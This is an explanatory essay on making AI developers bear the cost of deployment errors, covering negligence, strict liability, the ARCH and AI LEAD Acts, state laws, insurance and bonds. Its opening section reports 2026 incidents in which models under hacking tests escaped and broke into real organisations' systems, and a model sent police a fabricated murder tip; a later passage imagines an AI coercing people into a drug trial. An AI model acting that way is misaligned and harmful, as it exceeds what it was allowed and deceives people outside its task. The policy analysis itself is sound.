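# Making AI developers pay for deployment errors: liability, insurance, bonds and personal accountability

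## Who pays today when an AI system causes harm

An AI developer is a company that trains an AI model and decides whether to release or run it. When such a decision goes wrong, much of the loss can fall on people who had no part in it. Lawmakers, economists and legal scholars have proposed shifting that loss to the developer or its decision-makers through measures such as wider legal liability, compulsory insurance, bonds that a company forfeits after a disaster, and penalties that cut executives' pay.

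The proposals deal with deployment errors, which are decisions to release, connect or run a model that lead to harm outside the company, including during internal tests. Some cases also involve a deployer, a business that uses someone else's model in its own product or operations. Most of the debate concerns frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. In 2026 several of these labs disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers, and the aftermath shows fairly well who pays today.

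### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had left off the safeguards its public products carry in order to measure the models' maximum ability. It relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The models got out to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test.

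According to OpenAI's later technical report, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and staff traced it to the hacking evaluation. The on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the models' activity knocked out an internal software service, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, applied fixes, and let the hacking tests resume on July 7. The events that led to the intrusion began the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and told Hugging Face on July 20, a week after the break-in had ended.

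By then the models had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's own staff had detected the intruder and shut it out without knowing whose it was. They also had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what it had done, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

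OpenAI has borne costs too, but most of the known ones were for its own investigation, which used 3 million hours of processor time. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, valued that time at between $4 million and $15 million, with about $7 million as a safe estimate, and added that OpenAI may have just moved the computing power over from its research budget. Hugging Face got help with the forensic work and access to OpenAI's security programme. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, also asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what the models did and to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that the Hugging Face community could build cyber defences (The Next Web, *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). He did not ask for cash or file a lawsuit, and there is no public sign that OpenAI agreed.

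Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in California in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group argues that OpenAI is "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" and that this is an unfair business practice. It wants an injunction, a court order that would bar OpenAI from causing unauthorised access again, so even a complete victory would not pay Hugging Face for its lost time. OpenAI considers the suit without merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

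OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that ran the test environment.

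In the most serious case, a model extracted credentials from a company and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Another model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran, and used it to steal a security company's credentials. A third model broke into a company's web application. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published its findings, and neither had noticed anything. Without Anthropic's review, they would have had no reason to complain or claim damages. SecurityWeek later reported a fourth break-in, from January 2026, in a batch of transcripts that Anthropic's first search had missed.

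*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May, also during a test that Irregular ran. The model was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. Google said that it had contacted the affected organisations and that its testing partner had changed its procedures. Neither Anthropic's account nor Sabin's report mentions compensation.

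It is harder to say who made the error in these cases than in OpenAI's. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed that breaches at Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, not including the one at Hugging Face, all came from the same issue. Constantin sees this more as a failure of supplier management than as a story about what the models can do. But the labs chose to test with safeguards off, and Anthropic conceded that both it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections and watched the logs. Anthropic promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is not an admission of legal liability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, deliberately gave a Claude model internet access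 for its own test and the model took unauthorised actions online.

Some harms are also difficult to price. In July a Claude model under test used a public website to send Philadelphia police a fabricated tip about an unsolved homicide. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. Police are unlikely to bill the developer for any time detectives might lose to a false lead.

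Labs sometimes pay very large sums. A federal judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors who accused it of pirating their books to train Claude, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. That dispute was over how the company got its training data, not harm done by a model. Copyright law gives owners an established claim and lets courts set damages for each work. A company whose servers were broken into by an AI agent has much less established law to rely on.

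### The legal terms

Most people injured by an AI system in the United States would have to sue for negligence, which requires proving that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. A claimant suing OpenAI would probably point to the decision to resume testing on July 7, and OpenAI would answer that it had fixed the fault it knew about and could not have foreseen the next one.

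Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Courts have long applied this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The claimant still has to prove causation and loss, but doesn't have to prove that the defendant was careless.

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers of a defective product liable for the injuries it causes. Liability is strict for manufacturing flaws, but many American courts apply a test close to negligence when the claim concerns a product's design or warnings. Product liability fits the 2026 incidents badly because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

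Under limited liability, a company's shareholders can lose only what they invested. If the company owes more than it has, the injured parties are not paid in full.

Indemnification is a promise by one party to pay another's legal costs and damages. Companies commonly make this promise to their directors and senior executives. Businesses also make it to each other, so a contract between a lab and its testing supplier may determine who pays for a shared mistake before any court case.

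Companies usually buy directors' and officers' insurance, which covers claims made against their executives personally. With this insurance and indemnification by the company, an executive can lose a lawsuit and still pay little or nothing. Policies typically exclude deliberate fraud, but a rushed or careless decision to run a model would rarely count as fraud.

These rules are even harder to apply to AI agents, meaning models that take actions on a computer by themselves. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised legal experts' doubts. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no human chose the target, and it is unsettled whether the developer or the deployer is to blame. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a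 human without anyone being liable under current law. Lotz noted that a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Even so, the claimant must still identify a law that the company broke.

Stanciuc described two different fixes that members of Congress have proposed. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so a case would still depend on whether the developer took reasonable care. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible even if they did.

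### Why the share of the loss matters

Economists have a simple model of how a threat of payment affects care. A decider chooses how much to spend on precautions; call that amount *x*. The chance of harm is *p*(*x*), which falls as spending rises, and the harm would cost *H* if it happened. The decider expects to pay for only a fraction of the expected harm, the share borne, written *s*. It therefore picks the *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

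*x* + *s* · *p*(*x*) · *H*

The cost to everyone together is *x* + *p*(*x*) · *H*, without the *s*. When *s* equals 1, the two sums are equal, so the decider's cheapest choice is also the best one for society. When *s* is below 1, the decider spends too little on care. Suppose each extra dollar of care achieves a little less than the one before. The decider keeps spending until the last dollar cuts its own expected bill by exactly one dollar. If it bears a quarter of the harm, that last dollar prevents four dollars of expected harm in total. The next dollar would prevent nearly as much, but the decider has no financial reason to spend it.

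In a hypothetical case, a lab can spend $100 million on more tests before it releases a model, which would cut the chance of a $20 billion harm from 1% to 0.2%. Expected harm would fall from $200 million to $40 million, a saving of $160 million, which is $60 million more than the tests cost. Whether the lab runs them depends on how much of that $160 million it would otherwise have to pay itself.

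| Share borne | Lab's expected cost without the tests | Lab's expected cost with the tests | Cheaper choice for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 million | $140 million | Test |
| 62.5% | $125 million | $125 million | No difference |
| 25% | $50 million | $110 million | Do not test |
| 0% | $0 | $100 million | Do not test |

If safety tests cost $100 million and prevent $160 million of expected harm, a lab that bears all the harm will run them. A lab that bears only a quarter would save just $40 million by testing, so it releases the model as it is and leaves outsiders with $150 million of the $200 million in expected harm. Testing saves the lab money only if it bears more than 62.5% of the harm, which is the cost of the tests divided by the harm they prevent.

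A developer could easily end up paying for only a quarter of the harm it causes. Victims have to notice the harm, trace it to a developer, find a legal claim, win and then collect. If they won compensation for half of the harm and collected half of what they won, the developer would pay for 25% of it. Even if courts worked perfectly, a developer with only $5 billion in assets would pay at most a quarter of a $20 billion harm, because it would be judgment-proof, or unable to pay, for the other $15 billion.

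Publicity can still make a lab careful without a lawsuit. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when its models broke into Hugging Face, and Forlini expected its handling of the incident to affect the share price. An OpenAI engineer said the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security. But this pressure depends on how much attention a harm gets, so a minor harm that makes headlines may affect a lab more than a serious one that nobody hears about.

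The formula also treats a company as a single decision-maker, but the people who make its decisions each bear their own share of the losses. The responders who let OpenAI's tests continue in June did not stand to pay for Hugging Face's losses, and a senior executive with indemnification and insurance may not either. No one knows *p* or *H* for a frontier model with much confidence, and a lab that thinks the danger is a tenth of its true size will take too little care even if it expects to pay for all the harm.

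### What state law adds

Three states have passed safety laws for frontier developers that carry fines. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general must go to court to obtain penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

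New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers, as The Paypers (2026) reported in *New York RAISE Act*. The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

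Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two laws but adds annual independent audits from 2028. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Only California's law was therefore in force when the models under test escaped.

These fines are tiny compared with a frontier lab's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of November 2, or roughly $1 million every eight minutes. In the running example, testing would cost a lab that bears a quarter of the harm $60 million more than it would save the lab. A $1 million fine, even if it were certain, would close one-sixtieth of that gap, and New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation would close one-twentieth.

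The fines penalize a developer for failing to publish, report or keep to its own framework, rather than for causing harm. A developer can comply fully and still release a model that causes a disaster. The maximum fine does not rise with the size of the disaster, and the fines do not compensate the victims. California's SB 1047 would have tied some fines to the cost of training the model, but Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

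### Five positions on what should change

Supporters of strict liability want developers to pay for the harm their models cause even when they were careful. Others doubt that developers could pay after a catastrophe, and want labs to commit the money beforehand through insurance, bonds or an industry pool. Advocates of personal accountability want the executives responsible for harmful decisions to risk losing their pay, their jobs or, in the worst cases, their liberty. Defenders of existing law, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, think ordinary liability works better than new rules, and some would add a safe harbour, which protects developers from certain claims if they meet set safety conditions. A final group thinks compensation comes too late for the worst harms, and wants binding safety rules that developers must meet before releasing a model.

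## The case for strict liability: developers pay even when they were careful

A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for damage from debris even if it followed every safety rule. The owner of a tiger must pay if it bites a neighbour, however good the cage was. Weil, the Houston law professor who warned that current law might hold nobody liable for what an AI agent does, argues that courts should apply the same rule to frontier AI development. His reason, in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), is that it can do great damage even when the people in charge are careful.

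The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares frontier AI development to blasting, storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, has written a model bill along these lines for state legislatures.

### What negligence leaves out

Weil objects to negligence mainly because a developer can do everything expected of it and still release something dangerous. In his example, OpenAI runs all the standard tests on a new model, then someone jailbreaks it (gets past its safeguards) and uses it to run a massive internet scam. He thinks OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

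That may go too far, since a claimant could use the engineers' knowledge as evidence of carelessness. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, find it plausible that existing law would hold a developer liable for releasing a model without reasonably effective safeguards against misuse. But the claimant would have to show that a careful developer would have done better, and for some dangers nobody yet knows how to do better. Weil quotes a letter in which Anthropic told California lawmakers that in AI safety "best practices are the subject of original scientific research".

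In negligence cases, courts also tend to ask how carefully someone did something, and rarely whether they should have done it at all. If a driver in an SUV hits a pedestrian, Weil writes, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, examining a lab's tests but not its decision to train and deploy a system it understood poorly. Economists treat whether to do something at all as a question of activity level, meaning how much of a risky activity someone does, as opposed to how carefully they do it.

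In the running example, $40 million of expected harm remains after the lab spends $100 million on tests. Suppose a court would accept those tests as reasonable care, and the release is worth $30 million to the lab after it has paid for them. Under negligence, the lab would owe nothing for the remaining harm, so it releases the model. If nobody else benefits, the expected harm exceeds the total benefit by $10 million. Under strict liability, the lab expects to pay the $40 million, so it will hold the model back or release it more narrowly until it can bring the expected harm below $30 million.

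This argument works best when the lab can charge for the benefits of its model. If the same release, with an expected harm of $40 million, were worth $60 million to society but the lab could collect only $30 million, strict liability would block it even though its benefits exceed its expected harm. In response to concerns about innovation, Weil argues that customers would pay higher prices for models whose benefits outweigh their risks. But those prices wouldn't reflect benefits to people who never pay the lab, such as patients who recover because of a discovery that a model helped to make.

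The Future of Life Institute puts more weight on the difficulty of getting evidence. Developers make their design, training and safety choices inside the company, and the institute argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see". A claimant can demand internal documents through a lawsuit, but usually only after persuading a judge that there is a case to answer. Hugging Face would have had trouble even alleging that OpenAI was careless if OpenAI had not disclosed that it resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

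To find a developer negligent, courts would also need a standard of care. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish how careful companies must be when they develop AI tools. Under strict liability, a court can skip that question. Weil argues that labs understand their own models better than regulators do, so the law should make them pay for harm and let them work out how to prevent it.

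### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

American courts can apply strict liability to an activity without a new statute if they find it abnormally dangerous. Many follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a guide to the case law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. It lists six factors, which a court weighs together:

- whether the activity creates a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings
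- how likely it is that the harm will be great
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- whether the activity is a matter of common usage
- whether it is inappropriate to the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Van der Merwe and colleagues thought in 2024 that frontier AI might be risky enough to qualify for strict liability if models became able to carry out cyberattacks by themselves. Models did so in 2026, but the known damage was mostly stolen data and lost staff time, and a court could doubt that these count as harm to people, land or belongings. Claimants have better evidence that the harm could be great. Weil points out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

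Reasonable care can eliminate the risk of only some kinds of failure. Anthropic conceded that it and Irregular could have checked more carefully, so people suing over those break-ins might win a negligence claim without strict liability. The limits of reasonable care are a stronger argument for strict liability when a model passes every known test and then does something harmful.

Only a few companies train frontier models, which suggests that the activity is uncommon. But Eastland reported that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are deploying AI agents and tools. The later *Restatement (Third)* treats electricity supply as a common activity even where one company provides it, because the wires run to almost every building, and a developer could make the same argument about its models. A claimant could reply that courts still treat blasting as abnormally dangerous, even though almost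 every building contains the crushed stone it produces.

Location matters less for a model that can reach computers anywhere than for dynamite, which is much safer in a desert than in a city, though it may matter when a lab runs hacking tests on a system with an internet connection. Social value probably helps the developer, since Weil himself thinks AI could speed up economic growth and help cure major diseases. The *Restatement (Third)* drops both factors. Its test is whether the activity is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

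A claimant could make a respectable argument under either version, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are quite hesitant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Courts also usually refuse to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its control. For example, a company that sets off dynamite is strictly liable, but the dynamite's manufacturer generally is not. That rule would be a serious obstacle in a case about open weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own computers. A developer that runs the model on its own servers would find it harder to argue the model had left its control.

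### How strict the proposals are

A statute can settle these questions in advance. Most proposed statutes follow product liability, so the claimant must prove that the product was defective but not that the developer was careless.

The European Union has gone furthest in turning this approach into law. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024) applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.

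Developers escape liability under the directive if they prove that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter a lot for AI, although member states have some room to remove it. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position would get nothing. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use for work at all.

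The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims that fall outside the product directive therefore depend mostly on each country's own law.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. federal product liability bill, on September 29, 2025 (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). The bill would let people sue developers for careless design, careless warnings, broken promises about a product, or a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Only the last claim is strict. It applies even if the developer took "all possible care", and it covers foreseeable misuse. The Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) points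 out that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing flaws, where American product liability is usually strictest.

How strict the bill would be in practice depends on what counts as a defect. For design claims, the claimant must generally prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The bill links this test to the claim for careless design but doesn't define a defect for the strict claim, so a court might apply the test to both. Claimants would then still have to show that someone knew how to build a safer model, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable", which the bill also leaves undefined.

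Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a deployer's substantial and unexpected modification of the product. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim could instead recover from the deployer, which gives deployers a reason to check whether the developer could pay damages. The bill would also make contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability unenforceable. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it would apply to harm that occurred before its enactment, which could compensate earlier victims but would not change decisions developers had already made.

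Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, as a move towards product liability combined with a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026) also offers states a product liability bill, which is milder than its main proposal. The bill would treat frontier developers as manufacturers unless a third party had substantially altered the model. Routine fine-tuning (extra training for a particular use) would not count as a substantial alteration.

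In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service's *Trahan Unveils CLAIM Act Discussion Draft to Hold AI Developers Accountable* (2026). The draft proposes strict liability and concentrates on AI agents. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. Hugging Face was a third party because it had not bought the model that broke into its servers. The draft's terms may change before it becomes a bill.

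The strictest proposal is the model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. It declares the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous, so the claimant needs to prove neither carelessness nor a defect. In return, it covers only catastrophes. The harm must include at least one of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
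- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months

Deaths and injuries can also add up over 12 months across all of one developer's models, so a hundred separate fatal errors would count just as a single disaster would.

The ARCH Act applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and control a general model capable of causing such a catastrophe. It also covers anyone who controls a frontier developer through day-to-day managerial authority, which might include a founder who still runs the company. It exempts unaffiliated deployers, users, cloud providers and universities, although they remain liable under other laws. A developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

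If several frontier developers contributed to the model, each is liable for the whole loss, so a victim can collect all of it from the richest one, which can then recover shares from the others. A developer that publishes a model's weights is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those caused by modified versions. Someone who uses little computing power to strip the published model's safeguards would not be a frontier developer, so only the original developer would be liable under the act.

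| | EU directive | AI LEAD Act, strict claim | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The manufacturer, including an AI developer | The developer, or the deployer if the developer cannot pay | All frontier developers that contributed to the model |
| Harm covered | Individuals' deaths, injuries, and losses of property or data | Injury, property damage, and financial, reputational or emotional harm | Catastrophes above the bill's thresholds |
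| What the claimant must prove | Defect and causation | Defect and causation | Causation |
| Main limit on liability | Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time | A deployer's modification was the sole cause | Smaller harms are left to other law |

Developers often use contracts to pass their liability on to smaller businesses, according to the Future of Life Institute. The ARCH Act would therefore void any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the act. A court that read this clause literally could also void the developer's liability insurance, because the policy is an insurer's promise to indemnify the developer. A legislature that wanted developers to carry insurance would have to change the clause.

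None of the three laws in the table would clearly have made OpenAI pay Hugging Face without proof of carelessness. The EU directive excludes business losses. The strict liability claim in the AI LEAD Act concerns products that were defective at the time of sale or distribution, and OpenAI never meant to sell the prototype that did most of the damage. The ARCH Act covers a model that escapes during development, but the break-in fell far below its thresholds.

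### Charging for the disaster that nearly happened

The ARCH Act would make developers pay after a catastrophe, which is when they are least likely to have enough money. Weil's example is an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so victims could not collect the rest. If the disaster destroyed the legal system, nobody could sue.

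Weil would therefore use punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to charge developers for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and manipulates people into taking part when it can't recruit them honestly. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The harm is small enough to compensate, but it reveals that the system will deceive and coerce people in ways nobody intended. A more capable system with the same flaw might hide it until it could do far more damage. Weil would make the responsible company pay for that risk as well as the injuries.

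The amount depends on how often near misses happen. Let *q* be the chance of the disaster, *D* the harm it would do, and *p* the chance of a related smaller accident for which the victims can sue. The expected harm from the disaster is *q* · *D*. To collect that amount on average, a court must add this sum to the award each time the smaller accident happens:

*q* · *D* / *p*

Suppose a release carries a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which is $100 million of expected harm. If a smaller, related accident has a 1% chance of happening, the court adds $10 billion to the damages for that accident. A 1% chance of paying $10 billion costs the developer $100 million on average, so it has the same reason to reduce the risk as if it could pay for the disaster itself. Weil wants the charge to apply to the decision to train or deploy the system, and a lab that takes the risk but has no accident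 pays nothing.

The developer must be able to pay the larger award, which limits how large a disaster the method can cover. In the example, there are 100 near misses for every disaster, so if a developer could pay at most $20 billion, the court could charge it for a disaster of up to $2 trillion. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses per disaster, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only 10, they probably wouldn't motivate developers to prevent the most extreme harms. If near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as the United States does for drugs.

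The calculation also requires a court to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance of the disaster were 0.001% instead of 0.01%, the right award would be $1 billion, not $10 billion. Weil hopes technical safety researchers will develop ways to estimate such risks. Until they do, the two sides' experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten or more.

American law would have to change too. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the company in Weil's drug trial might have been neither. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the ordinary damages will satisfy the Constitution. If the ordinary damages for the near miss were $50 million, an extra $10 billion in punitive damages would be 200 times as much. A legislature could tell courts to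 consider the wider risk, but it could not remove the constitutional limit.

### Misuse, causation and foreseeability

Developers can object that they should not pay for a crime someone else committed with their model. Courts usually don't hold a defendant liable for a third party's misuse that the defendant could not have foreseen. Van der Merwe and colleagues think many kinds of AI misuse would count as foreseeable, because the companies themselves warn about them. Still, some courts have protected gun makers even when the misuse was foreseeable, and Congress gave gun makers and dealers broad protection by statute in 2005.

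Weil answers that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, while AI developers can build safeguards that block some uses and allow others. This answer is weaker for open weights, since users can remove the safeguards. Supporters of strict liability then have to rely on the activity-level argument that a developer that knows it cannot prevent misuse can still decide not to publish the weights. The Institute for Law & AI told US senators that existing law will do too little to deter malicious misuse.

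Strict liability gives claimants much less help with proving causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses a model to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which model. The EU directive's presumptions would help some claimants. So would a rule in the AI LEAD Act that would let a court infer a defect, without proof of exactly what went wrong, if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one. The ARCH Act has no comparable rule. Its joint liability helps victims who know which model harmed them but not which of its developers was responsible.

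Some contributions to risk are too indirect for any of these rules to cover. Weil thinks that when Meta released the Llama 3.1 weights in 2024, it may have helped other developers catch up and so pushed the leading labs to rush out new products. If one of those products did harm, nobody could plausibly sue Meta. He also accepts that liability would leave labs with too little reason to do safety research that benefits their competitors.

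Foreseeability can limit strict liability too. Someone who keeps a tiger is strictly liable if it bites a visitor, but not if the visitor trips over it while it sleeps, because tripping isn't a danger particular to tigers. Weil would hold developers liable only for foreseeable harms that come from what makes frontier AI dangerous. A court would have to decide how precisely the developer must have foreseen the harm. If the developer need only have foreseen that a model might break into other companies' computers, then after 2026 developers can hardly deny having foreseen it, but if the claimant must show that the developer could have predicted the exact method, many claims would fail.

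A foreseeability test can also reward developers for not looking for risks. In a separate article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He considers liability alone "in certain respects perverse" because society depends heavily on developers to discover those risks. The ARCH Act partly avoids this problem by making a developer that runs a closed model liable for any catastrophe the model causes, whether or not the developer looked for the danger. But the Act's rule for open weights covers only reasonably foreseeable harm, so developers that release them might still choose not to investigate.

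## The case for money set aside in advance: insurance, bonds and industry pools

Strict liability cannot make a developer pay money it does not have. In the running example, a lab with only $5 billion in assets could pay at most a quarter of the $20 billion harm, even if victims always won in court. Tests costing $100 million would save it only $40 million, so it would release the model without them.

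The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A harsher rule would not change the lab's choice, because the lab would already lose everything if the harm happened. It would test only if it had more than $12.5 billion to lose. Supporters of advance funding therefore want someone else's money committed before the release, so that an insurer, a guarantor, investors or rival labs have a reason to charge the lab for its risks or to monitor it.

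In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) examined which AI companies could pay a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay and that many smaller developers could not. OpenAI's and Anthropic's ability to pay would depend on whether investors gave them more money. In mid-2025, when Trout compiled his figures, he put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion. Anthropic has since taken in $17 billion in a single quarter, although any of it already promised to suppliers is not available to victims. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, but did this analysis before he joined.

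### Compulsory insurance

Under an insurance mandate, a developer would have to buy liability cover before it trained or released a frontier model. If the developer was liable for harm, the insurer would pay the victims. A judgment-proof developer has little reason to buy this cover voluntarily, since much of the premium would go towards compensating other people for losses that the developer would never have to pay for itself.

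Suppose the policy covers the whole $20 billion and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is $200 million if the lab skips the tests and $40 million if it runs them. Testing therefore saves the lab $160 million in premiums, more than the tests cost. The lab can no longer escape most of the loss through bankruptcy, because it pays for the risk in advance.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the lab has tested. If the insurer charges $200 million either way, testing doesn't lower the lab's premium. And because the insurer covers the loss, the lab has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard.

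One way to limit it is a deductible, the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays. If the policy pays only after the lab has lost its own $5 billion, the lab keeps its original $40 million incentive to test, even at a flat premium. If the insurer can also see the tests, testing cuts the fair premium for the other $15 billion from $150 million to $30 million, and the lab saves the full $160 million. Weil prefers this arrangement, according to Trout, but it means the lab must go bankrupt before the insurer pays anything.

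Insurers can also inspect a lab before they cover it, require particular safeguards, and keep checking after selling the policy. They can refuse to pay if the lab was grossly negligent, but this would leave victims with claims against a bankrupt company. A mandate meant to compensate victims would have to make the insurer pay them anyway and then recover what it could from the lab.

Pricing is harder because insurers normally set premiums from records of past losses, and nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. Trout accepts that insurers would struggle to judge one lab's technical risk, and expects premiums to depend on things insurers can easily check, such as the size of the company and how widely it deploys its models. Those premiums wouldn't reward the tests in the running example, but they would make a wider release more expensive, which could discourage releases that aren't worth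 the risk even after careful testing.

The wording of the policy matters as much as its price. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. If a mandate let insurers keep those exclusions, a lab could comply and still have no cover for an AI system that shut down a power grid. Large companies might also try to meet the mandate with a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Trout would not allow this, because a captive's money comes from the company whose decisions it is supposed to check.

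Insurance also depends on liability. A California policy working group suggested in a draft report that insurance could make AI companies pay for more of the harm they cause society. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, replied that companies that do not expect to be held liable have no reason to buy insurance. Forcing them to buy it would not solve the problem, because premiums would not track the risk. In the running example, if a safe harbour protected the lab from every claim, the fair premium would be zero whether or not the lab tested.

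When a claimant must prove negligence, an insurer can reduce its payouts by preventing accidents or by hiring better lawyers. Trout thinks strict liability would make prevention the better investment.

### Bonds

A developer that posts a bond commits money before a release and forfeits it if a stated harm happens or the developer breaks a promise. With a cash bond, a government agency or an independent trustee holds the money. With a surety bond, the developer pays a fee to a guarantor, which promises to pay if the bond is forfeited. If the guarantor has to pay, it can demand the money back from the developer, whereas an insurer normally bears the loss itself.

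A cash bond funded only with a judgment-proof developer's own money keeps that money available to victims but does not increase the developer's incentive to test. If the lab in the example put its whole $5 billion into a bond, it could not spend the money or pay it out to shareholders before victims could claim it. But the lab would still have only $5 billion to lose, so testing would still save it $40 million. For testing to be worthwhile, the lab would have to raise another $7.5 billion from investors or find a guarantor for that amount.

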